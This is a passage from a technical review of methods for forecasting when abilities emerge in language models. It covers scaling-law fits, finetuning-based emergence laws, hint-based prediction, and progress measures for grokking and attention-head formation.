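The results were more worrying on eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the examples in the prompt follow a deliberately unusual pattern. On five of them, the success rate grew faster with model size than the formula predicts, so the line that should have been straight bent. On the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely to tell whether the line bent. If a researcher extended a straight line from the small models on such a task, the ability would appear at a smaller size than forecast, which is more dangerous than appearing at a larger one.

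Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. They prove that needing several reasoning steps can't explain it if each step follows the formula, because progress would eventually slow to the pace of the hardest step. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits, parts of the network that can each solve the task, and that a faster-improving circuit overtakes the others as models grow. A formula with two circuits fitted the five curves better, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two, each task had only 20 questions, and the researchers fitted the formula to results they already had. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict results on these tasks. If they are right about the cause, measurements of small models may mostly reflect a weaker circuit and give little indication of the one that later overtakes it.

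### Finetuning as a preview of larger models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave weak models extra training on the task (finetuning) rather than more attempts. The finetuned models began to beat chance earlier in pretraining than models that only saw a few worked examples in the prompt. More finetuning data moved this point earlier still. A researcher can measure how far the point moves with different amounts of data and use this to estimate where it would be without finetuning.

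Like Du and colleagues, they describe a model's progress by its pretraining loss instead of its size. They approximate the score on a task with a line that stays flat and then rises:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B.

Here B is the score before the ability appears, A is how steeply the score rises afterwards, and E is the loss at which the rise begins, called the point of emergence. For D finetuning examples, they model this point as

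E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants. They call this formula an emergence law.

To apply it, they finetuned many checkpoints of one model on random subsets of the task's training data, some with only a few hundred examples, and fitted both formulas together. They gave more weight to the smaller subsets, which are closest to the case they wanted to predict. They then lowered D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. They could not set D to zero because log 0 is undefined, but they found that its exact value mattered little within a reasonable range.

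Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The 3-billion model stayed near chance on all four throughout its training, while the two larger ones eventually improved. The researchers fitted the emergence law to the 3-billion checkpoints alone, and all four forecasts met their criterion for success by coming within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) of the true point of emergence.

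They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, they could still predict the point of emergence using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from earlier checkpoints failed, some by too much to fit on the published plots. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded, and the 3.9 figure is based on the earlier success.

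The tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues treat a 0.15-nat drop in loss as equivalent to growing a model from 70 to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats means being off by a factor of nearly three in model size, although the factor would be lower for smaller models, whose loss falls faster. A forecast counted as successful could therefore be wrong by about as much as how far ahead it predicted. The abilities had also already appeared in the larger models, and the researchers compared versions of the formula on the same four tasks.

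In the experiment with larger models, Snell and colleagues predicted a result they did not already know. The 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved at most 0.16 percent of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. After finetuning all three, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model trained on the same data.

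Nobody knows why finetuning moves the point of emergence. It may speed up a change that pretraining would eventually have caused, or it may only bring out an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues expect finetuning to be less informative for tasks that combine many skills, such as the tasks AI agents perform. A forecaster might particularly want warning before models become able to do such tasks.

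### From compute to loss to task score

A third approach first predicts a loss from the amount of training compute, then predicts the task score from that loss. Meta used this approach for Llama 3. It related compute to the log probability of the correct option on multiple-choice questions, then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that log probability.

The first stage has the better record. Marin, an open research project, published a forecast in advance for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2 percent of the model's final loss and took 300 times less compute than the training run. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the full set of 88 runs as 81 small ones for fitting the law and seven larger ones for checking it. *Meta Models* (2026) puts the Delphi team's average forecast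 error on those seven at 0.018 nats. An error of that size per token on a 20-token answer would still put the predicted success rate off by a factor of about 1.4.

The second stage works only if small and large models with the same loss get about the same score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports evidence that this holds across changes in scale and architecture as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Forecasts therefore work best within a family of models trained on the same data.

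*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses a "ladder" of small models trained in the same way as the target. The method first predicts the target's loss on the task itself, rather than on general text, and then predicts its score from that loss. In the hardest test, the target was the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and the whole ladder used 0.45 percent as much compute. The forecasts were within 3 percentage points of the actual scores on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage) and on two tests of physical and social common sense. They were worse on the ARC science questions, where scores vary more.

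Krajewski and colleagues argue that the intermediate step does more harm than good, because errors in the predicted loss carry over into the score. They trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted accuracy directly to training compute. Their formula is again an exponential of a power law:

−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that chance is zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. In a comparison on models with more compute than any used for fitting, its average error was 2.0 percent of the true score. The two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 6.4 and 6.7 percent. On ARC Challenge, one two-stage curve fitted the small models better than a direct alternative did but predicted the large ones less accurately.

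However, the direct formula can't forecast an ability that has yet to appear. Krajewski and colleagues excluded every run that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, because such low scores are too noisy, and their largest targets had only 6.7 times as much compute as the models they fitted. The two-stage method can use the loss of a model whose accuracy is at chance, but it still requires estimating how loss relates to accuracy from models that have the ability. Every Delphi run smaller than the largest scored near zero on GSM8K, so the team estimated this relationship from other developers' models.

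### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice score can fall even while the probability of the correct option rises, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20 and the most probable wrong option 0.15, so it answers correctly. In a larger model, these become 0.40 and 0.45. The probability of the correct option has doubled, as a smooth trend might predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

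Such reversals don't necessarily cancel out over a large test, as Schaeffer and colleagues explain in their 2024 study of multiple-choice benchmarks. Suppose two models both assign a probability of 0.4 to the correct option on every question. The first always divides the other 0.6 evenly among three wrong options, so it gets every question right. The second does this on half of the questions but puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option on the rest, so it scores 50 percent. If the favored wrong option varies evenly across questions, the average probability of each wrong option is 0.2 for both models. A forecaster who knew the average probability of every option therefore couldn't tell which model had the perfect score.

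A model always chooses the correct option when that option has more than half of the probability assigned to the available choices. Below one half, the option's probability is a poor guide to whether the model will answer correctly. Some predictions can still be accurate, as the ladder's forecasts show. This could be because the probabilities of right and wrong options kept a stable relationship on those tests as models grew. A forecaster can't assume that this relationship will continue, especially on a test where all the small models score at chance.

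### How often the fits hold

In the largest recent check of this assumption, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, performance worsened with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to fit, or suddenly improved.

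They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate projects. CommonsenseQA improved cleanly in one project but rose and fell in the other, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The comparison between models also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead.

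The 39 percent figure is the share of tasks on which one family of curves fits well, so it doesn't mean that 61 percent of forecasts fail. Another formula might describe some of the sudden improvements, but it would have to predict them before they begin. Lourie and colleagues classify these tasks as irregular partly because S-shaped curves are hard to extrapolate. Gadre and colleagues had found clearer trends by averaging over dozens of tasks, but such averages are of little use for predicting when a particular ability will appear.

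Krajewski's results look much better because the conditions were more favorable. All the models in the main experiment followed one recipe, the benchmarks were popular, and the researchers discarded runs near chance. The results still depended on the training data, since performance on mathematics and code fell to chance when the researchers trained another set of models only on general web text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) draws the same contrast between controlled experiments, where simple laws often work, and realistic ones, where differences in training and noise in the scores frequently make them fail.

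A curve that fits the available data well can still forecast poorly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes forecasts of a model's final HellaSwag score from checkpoints in the first eighteenth of its training. Curves based on overall loss and on a task-specific measure both fitted those checkpoints well, but the forecast from overall loss was off by 9 percentage points and the task-specific forecast by 0.3.

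### How far ahead forecasts reach

When models already solve some of a benchmark, their results can be used to forecast the pass rate of a model trained with much more compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this by fitting only models trained with less compute and predicting the pass rate of the one trained with the most. The forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. This result comes from one benchmark and one set of models.

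Van Adrichem and colleagues predict the furthest ahead from models that score near zero, by giving the models hints that make the tasks easier. Their simplest hints reveal part of a worked solution. In another version, the small model writes its answer jointly with a stronger teacher model that can see the full solution. For each token, the method adds the small model's scores for the candidate tokens to H times the teacher's scores. When H is zero, the small model works alone, and as H grows, the teacher increasingly determines the answer.

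With enough help, even models that fail the original test get some questions right, and their accuracy rises smoothly with H. The researchers found that more help has much the same effect as more training compute. Leaving out limits for the lowest and highest possible scores, their law is

accuracy = σ(β₁ × C + β₂ × H + β₃),

where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, C is the logarithm of compute, and the βs are constants. If β₂ were twice β₁, for example, raising H by 0.5 would help as much as ten times the compute. A researcher can fit the law to small models at many hint levels, then set H to zero and C to the size of the larger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues see repeated sampling and finetuning as versions of the same idea, since both vary a second quantity that makes success easier to observe.

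On GSM8K, the law was fitted to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 floating-point operations (a measure of compute). These models solved no more than about 2 percent of the problems without hints. The law's prediction for a model with a thousand times more compute was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve fitted to the unhinted scores of the same models was 13 points too low, but one fitted to only the three smallest models was too high. The near-zero scores evidently gave little information about where the curve would rise.

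This prediction reaches much further than Snell's, but it comes from one benchmark and one model family, and the largest model already existed when the researchers made the prediction. They averaged several training runs with different seeds at nearly every size. With only one run per size, the average error over a range of forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Beyond a tenfold increase in compute, one of the two simpler hinting methods was substantially too low and the other substantially too high, so their average did well partly because their errors offset each other. Across five pairs of model family and benchmark, the researchers report a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary curve. They chose these pairs so that some models in each family scored zero and others did not.

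Methods that forecast further ahead give more warning. If a developer quadrupled its training compute every year, a method that could forecast up to four times current compute would give one year's notice, and one that could forecast up to a thousand times would give about five. But PassUntil requires a reliable way to check answers, finetuning requires training examples, and hinting requires verified solutions or a teacher that can already do the task. For a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown, someone would first have to write this material. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose hinting for safety tests but have not tried it on any.

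## Gradual progress hidden before grokking

The forecasts described so far rely on small models' answers. When a single network changes abruptly during training, researchers can also examine its internal workings at each checkpoint. They have done this most thoroughly for grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to generalize.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One table gave the results of division modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed the network that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

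The network got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen half of the examples barely improved until about step 100,000, and approached 100 percent only after almost a million steps. The loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again, so a forecaster who followed it during the rise would have concluded that the network was getting worse. A finer scoring rule, which smooths out some jumps across model sizes, doesn't help here because the loss is already fine-grained.

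The wait also depended heavily on the amount of training data. For a table of ways to rearrange five objects, the researchers reduced the training data from 30 to 25 percent of the table. Each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent, so the full reduction made the wait five to eight times as long. The time to memorize the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, so it gave little indication of how long generalization would take. With much more data, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy. On some other tables, the networks never generalized within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when they trained on 95 percent of the entries.

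### Hidden progress on parity tasks

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a similar plateau on a task that rules out memorization. A network receives a string of n bits and must predict whether the number of ones among k of them is odd or even, without being told which k. If n is 50 and k is 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of bits. A prediction based on only two of the three correct bits is still right just half the time, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

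The networks saw new random examples at every step, yet most types performed at chance for a long time before their error fell rapidly. Judging by the error alone, this looks like a random search that eventually finds the right set. If training were such a search, no measurement could give advance warning, because a random search is no closer to succeeding after a thousand failures than it was at the start.

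Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject this explanation. A random search among 19,600 sets would succeed on its first guess about 50 times in a million, but in a million training runs they saw no successes near the start. The time to success also depended mainly on a network's initial weights, since runs that started from the same weights finished at similar times even when they saw different examples. This suggests that the timing is partly determined before training begins, although it doesn't give forecasters a way to predict the timing from the weights.

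Barak and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows that each training step during the plateau slightly strengthens the network's response to the relevant bits. This happens because the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights), averaged over all possible inputs, already differs between the relevant bits and the others. For an idealized network that multiplies k learned sums of its inputs, they prove that the error stays at 49 percent or more for nearly all of the time before the network succeeds.

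A simplified calculation for k = 3 shows how steady growth can remain invisible. Let w be the weight that each of the three sums gives to its relevant bit. The correct rule then contributes to the output with a strength of w³. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, so w grows at a rate proportional to w². If w starts at 0.01 and we choose the unit of time to make this rate exactly w², the result is:

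| Time | Weight w | Strength of the correct rule, w³ | 1/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 98 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 99 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

The correct rule has almost no effect on the output for the first 90 units of time and dominates it nine units later. But 1/w falls in a straight line, so a forecaster who measured w at times 0 and 50 could extend the line and predict the jump almost exactly.

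This forecaster would have to know which weights to watch, how they grow, and how strong the rule must be before it affects accuracy. The designer of a parity task knows the relevant bits in advance, but for most behaviors of real networks, nobody knows which weights to watch.

### The algorithm inside a network that grokked

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for progress measures, a term they took from Barak's work, by working out exactly how a trained network computes its answers. A progress measure changes more smoothly than the behavior it tracks, begins to change before that behavior jumps, and has a causal link to the jump.

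The researchers trained a single-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 for training and the rest for testing. Every update used all the training pairs, so one training step was also one epoch (a complete pass through the training data). They set weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to a strength of 1. The network quickly memorized the training pairs but began to answer the others correctly only after roughly 10,000 epochs.

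Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to add by rotating around a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the network represents each input number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and a full turn of the circle takes care of starting again from 0 after 112. The middle of the network combines the two inputs using standard trigonometric identities:

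cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last step gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

The network used five key frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle to identify the correct answer, but the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. If the network simply adds the scores for all five, the correct answer gets 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because numbers that lie close together on one circle are usually far apart on the others.

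The evidence for this explanation is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with this sum lowers the loss. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output greatly increases the loss, while keeping only the key frequencies lowers it by 70 percent.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then examined the checkpoints to see when this algorithm developed. They wrote the network's output scores as a sum of waves of different frequencies so that they could keep some frequencies and delete others.

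Restricted loss is the network's loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies and a constant. It measures how well the network would do if it relied only on the rotation algorithm. A fall in restricted loss therefore shows that the algorithm is becoming useful, even if the full network still gets unseen pairs wrong.

Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs with only the five key frequencies deleted. Deleting them does little damage to a memorized table, which should spread over many frequencies, but much more to a network that depends on rotation. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network relies less on memorization.

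Together, the two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

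During memorization, the network learns the training pairs without using the frequencies it will later depend on. During circuit formation, it gradually shifts from memorization to the rotation algorithm, although its ordinary training and test losses barely move. The sum of its squared weights also falls, which suggests that weight decay is driving the shift. Both methods work on the training pairs, but the rotation algorithm uses smaller weights.

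Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup because the memorized answers interfere until then. If, for a pair the network has never seen, the rotation algorithm adds 6 points to the score of the correct answer and the remnants of memorization add 10 to a wrong one, the network gets the question wrong. Once weight decay has reduced the 10 points to 5, the network gets it right, even if the rotation algorithm hasn't changed. On a training pair, both methods favor the correct answer, so training accuracy stays at 100 percent throughout.

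In these invented numbers, the link function from the underlying metric to behavior compares two quantities, and accuracy changes when one overtakes the other. Both quantities can change gradually, but if they cross at about the same time for most unseen pairs, test accuracy rises abruptly.

### Whether the measures could have predicted the jump

The rotation algorithm formed well before test accuracy rose, and restricted loss began to fall while test loss was still flat. Someone looking back at the completed run can see that generalization was coming. But the researchers calculated restricted loss using five key frequencies they had found in the finished network. A forecaster at epoch 5,000 would not have known them, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 distinct frequencies for addition modulo 113.

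Instead of testing all these combinations, a forecaster might only need to track the strength of each frequency and watch for a few that grow. Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies. This requires knowing that the network represents numbers as waves, but not which frequencies it will settle on. In their network, the Gini coefficient rose sharply during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping, so it gave much less warning than the measure that relied more on hindsight.

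Even with the right frequencies, a forecaster would need to know what value of restricted loss marks the jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general notion of criticality that would let them predict when the jump will happen. Restricted loss alone may not be enough to predict this. In the example above, two networks with equally good rotation algorithms would generalize at different times if one had more memorization left to remove. The strength of weight decay also affects how long removal takes, and the researchers found that networks trained with weaker weight decay took much longer to grok.

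Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a method that discourages complex solutions). Yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most extreme example, which generalized after nearly a million steps. The results may differ because Power and colleagues trained for 25 times as many steps, or because random variation in their smaller batches of training data had an effect similar to regularization. Either way, weight decay can't explain the timing in every case of grokking.

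The experiment also doesn't show how often the measures would give a false alarm. In one collection of arithmetic runs, Howe found that networks prevented from generalizing showed stronger signs of progress than networks about to generalize.

The idea that memorization competes with a general algorithm has nevertheless led to some successful predictions. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, Varma and colleagues (2023) reasoned that weight decay favors the solution that needs smaller weights. A memorized table has to grow with the number of training examples, while an algorithm for addition doesn't, so memorizing should need smaller weights below some critical number of examples. They predicted that a network that had already generalized would go back to memorizing if trained further on a small enough dataset, and that networks trained on datasets near the critical size would generalize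 only partly. They then observed both effects. The theory predicts whether a network will generalize, but not the step at which it will happen.

### Networks that learn other operations

The frequencies used for modular addition have no obvious meaning in other tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested whether the approach extends to other tasks by training networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, in which doing any two in sequence has the same result as doing a single operation in the set.

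Their general algorithm uses a representation of a group, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Nanda's algorithm is a special case in which each matrix rotates a circle by a certain angle.

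On the rearrangement task, Chughtai and colleagues defined restricted and excluded loss using the representations the trained network relied on. They found the same three phases, with some overlap, and test performance again jumped during cleanup. They also found the algorithm in both transformers and a simpler type of network, trained on seven groups. The general explanation therefore holds for more than modular addition, although all these tasks are closely related.

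In 50 runs on the rearrangement task that differed only in their seeds, the networks varied in which representations they relied on, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. One network grokked in two separate steps because it learned two representations at different times. A forecaster who reused the list of key representations from an earlier run might therefore track the wrong ones in the next.

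Still, the rearrangement task has only six candidate representations apart from a trivial one, so a forecaster who already knew the general algorithm could follow all six during a new run. This would remove much of the need to study the finished network first. Chughtai and colleagues plotted this kind of information to explain how their networks had developed, but they didn't use it to forecast. They suggest that the initial weights might even be enough to predict which features a network will learn.

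Tracking all six would not necessarily show when grokking would occur. In the main run, the network learned the simplest representation at around epoch 250. This representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, so it can narrow 120 possible answers to 60 but can't single out the right one. The network did not learn the other representation it needed until around epoch 50,000. An alarm based on the simplest representation would have gone off very early and would not have indicated the long wait that followed.

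### Later tests of advance warning

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that earlier measures describe what happens inside networks that grok without proving that it has to happen. In their theory, weight decay spreads the embeddings evenly. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a network represents an input symbol. They propose tracking the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

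MED = (1/p) × Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖,

where φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, and the sum runs over all p numbers, with 0 following the last. This is easy to calculate at any checkpoint, and requires no list of key frequencies.

Gu and colleagues recommend MED because it changes in nearly the same way as test loss. It can therefore track generalization without a test set, but it gives no advance warning because it moves together with test loss. They also define a progress measure as any quantity that shows whether the event is occurring. This definition drops the requirement that the measure change before the event, which is the property a forecaster needs most.

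Lin and Wang (2026) tested advance warning more directly in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. They trained networks to say whether two numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity. The correct rule forms a checkerboard pattern over all possible pairs, so they could separate the part of the output that followed the rule from the rest. They calculated versions of restricted and excluded loss for four runs that grokked clearly.

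Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss did. In one typical run, the network had memorized its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95 percent test accuracy at about epoch 9,625, so 50 epochs is a very short warning. Lin and Wang measured every 25 epochs at this stage, so the lead was only about two measurements long. Excluded loss did not rise until around the time of generalization.

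They also tested two measures modeled on Barak's. The weights' distance from their initial values leveled off early in training. The strength of the checkerboard pattern inside the network stayed near zero until about the time test loss fell. None of the measures revealed gradual progress well ahead of the jump, even though the researchers had built the correct rule into them from the start.

This result is compatible with Nanda's because the task and the network were different. Grokking is unusual on this task. Of the 1,000 runs that Lin and Wang trained, only 105 had a long plateau followed by a clear jump and high final accuracy, and the four runs came from this group. Together, the two results show that a progress measure can provide thousands of epochs of warning in one setting and almost none in another. A forecaster would need to know beforehand which kind of network was being trained.

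Lin and Wang did find an earlier change by disturbing the training. They restarted a run from a saved checkpoint, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, and then returned it to normal. Early in the plateau, the size of the disturbance had no consistent relationship with when the network generalized. Later, larger increases in weight decay reliably brought generalization forward, and larger decreases delayed it. In the parity task, this pattern was in place about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90 percent test accuracy. The pattern also appeared on a sparse parity task and on modular addition, where they did not select runs by how they grokked.

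As performed, however, the experiment can't give advance warning, because finding out whether a disturbance speeds up generalization requires training the disturbed network until it generalizes. For one of the runs, this meant training 3,310 separate branches. The experiment shows that the network changes internally long before its test accuracy does, but a forecaster would need a way to detect that change from the checkpoint alone.

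Total weight size is an obvious candidate because calculating it doesn't require understanding the network, but the evidence is mixed. It fell during circuit formation in Nanda's network, and Lin and Wang also saw it shrink before generalization on sparse parity and modular addition. But on their main parity task, it stayed within about 4 percent of its starting value throughout the plateau. *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a detector based on how clearly a network separates different classes of input, reports that weight size usually changes at or after the jump.

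Other researchers have looked for general signals that don't depend on a particular algorithm. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks the commutator defect, which describes the shape of the loss around the network's current weights. At every learning rate (the size of each training step), the defect spiked before test accuracy rose in the plotted runs on translating simple commands and on measuring how deeply brackets are nested. On the command task, a power law closely fit the relationship between the time of the spike and the later time of grokking (R² = 0.99).

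That close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs used different learning rates. A lower rate tends to delay everything that happens in training, so almost any event partway through a run would correlate strongly with the time of grokking. A better test would be to keep the learning rate fixed and check whether the signal can distinguish runs that generalize early from runs that generalize late.

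*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a critical value of spectral entropy as the missing threshold. Spectral entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the variation in a network's internal values. The critical value varied by less than 3 percent between seeds, although the number of steps the networks took to pass through the same changes varied by a factor of 2.9. The paper suggests finding the threshold in a pilot run and using a fitted formula to predict when the full run will grok. It also proposes that a network whose entropy has stopped falling is unlikely to generalize with further training.

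A stable threshold is an advantage over Nanda's measures, which lacked one, but the pilot run has to use a task similar enough for the threshold to carry over. *ILDR* also casts doubt on this kind of signal, reporting that spectral measures of the weights generally provide little lead time. Both claims may be true, but of different networks.

It is less clear whether any of this applies to large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively on narrow, closed tasks, and that nobody has shown the quantitative findings transfer to large-scale pretraining. It does describe similar sequences in language models. In one experiment, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement. In another, the components that retrieve facts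 formed during a plateau in learning those facts.

These experiments suggest that internal changes can come before new abilities in language models too. But according to the survey, researchers made nearly all such discoveries by studying the completed mechanism and then working backward through the checkpoints. Few studies have measured both lead time and false alarms on new runs. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) did so for grokking, but tested its detector on only five runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

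## Predicting when a jump will occur in a single training run

Two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds can gain an ability at different times, and one may never gain it. A forecast based only on the recipe would be the same for both, so researchers have looked for signs of a coming jump within each training run.

### One recipe, two groups of outcomes

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks did either well or badly on the longer sums, with few in between.

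As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of networks that scored above 20 percent mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those that succeeded. The chance of success can therefore change smoothly with size even though each network either has the ability or lacks it.

Suppose the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a clean jump, with every failure at a smaller size than every success. The jump could fall between any two neighboring sizes, and repeating the experiment with new random seeds would often move it.

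Zhao and colleagues found one sudden change in the odds that a network would learn the task. Single-layer networks never learned it, however wide they were, and a group of successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers. Most networks failed until they were even larger. A researcher who trained only one network of each size would therefore probably overestimate the smallest size that can learn the task.

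Exact-match scoring alone could create two groups. If one network gets each of 40 tokens right 90 percent of the time and another 99 percent, their exact-match scores are about 1 and 67 percent. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and still found the two groups.

Training large language models hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers imitated the effect of different random seeds. They took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They trained 80 copies on each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers. With 10 percent, one group stayed near zero and another scored at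 or above chance. With over 20 percent, every copy scored around chance or higher.

The split was again visible in the loss on MMLU, but the distribution of overall training loss across the 80 copies had a single peak. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because the copies shared most of their starting weights and mainly differed in whether they relearned the answer format. However, a grammar experiment with networks trained from scratch gave a similar result. Most six-layer networks learned the correct rule for forming English questions and scored 100 percent, while some scored 0 percent because they learned a simpler rule that also fitted their training examples.

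### Attention patterns that form abruptly

These experiments compared finished networks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined when abilities appear during training. It used Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size.

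In one test, the model saw a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All twenty models with 160 or 410 million parameters did, but at widely varying points in training, with the larger ones learning earlier on average. In the plotted run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the change could have taken hundreds of steps. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because probability is a continuous metric.

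Baherwani and colleagues attribute the jump to attention heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer that assigns a weight to each token so far and passes forward information from each token in proportion to its weight.

They tested this explanation by patching, which means copying part of one network's internal activity into another. They gave the same prompt to the first checkpoint that had the ability and to the one just before it. They replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier checkpoint with the pattern from the later one, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. After testing each head this way, they patched the 16 most helpful heads together, which recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already do much of the remaining work, but its heads were attending to the wrong tokens.

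The evidence is strongest for individual prompts, and it comes from elementary tasks. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. The 16 most helpful heads for one prompt overlapped with those for another by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent for heads chosen at random.

The researchers tested the idea more directly on artificial tasks, where they knew the right attention pattern. On one task with long inputs, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the attention weights toward the right pattern, the networks began learning almost immediately.

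Patching can't forecast a jump because it requires a checkpoint from after the jump. But in the string-copying test, two heads had to work together, one attending to the preceding token and the other to the token that the model should copy. If one of two necessary heads usually forms first, its appearance could serve as a warning.

### Induction heads and their precursor

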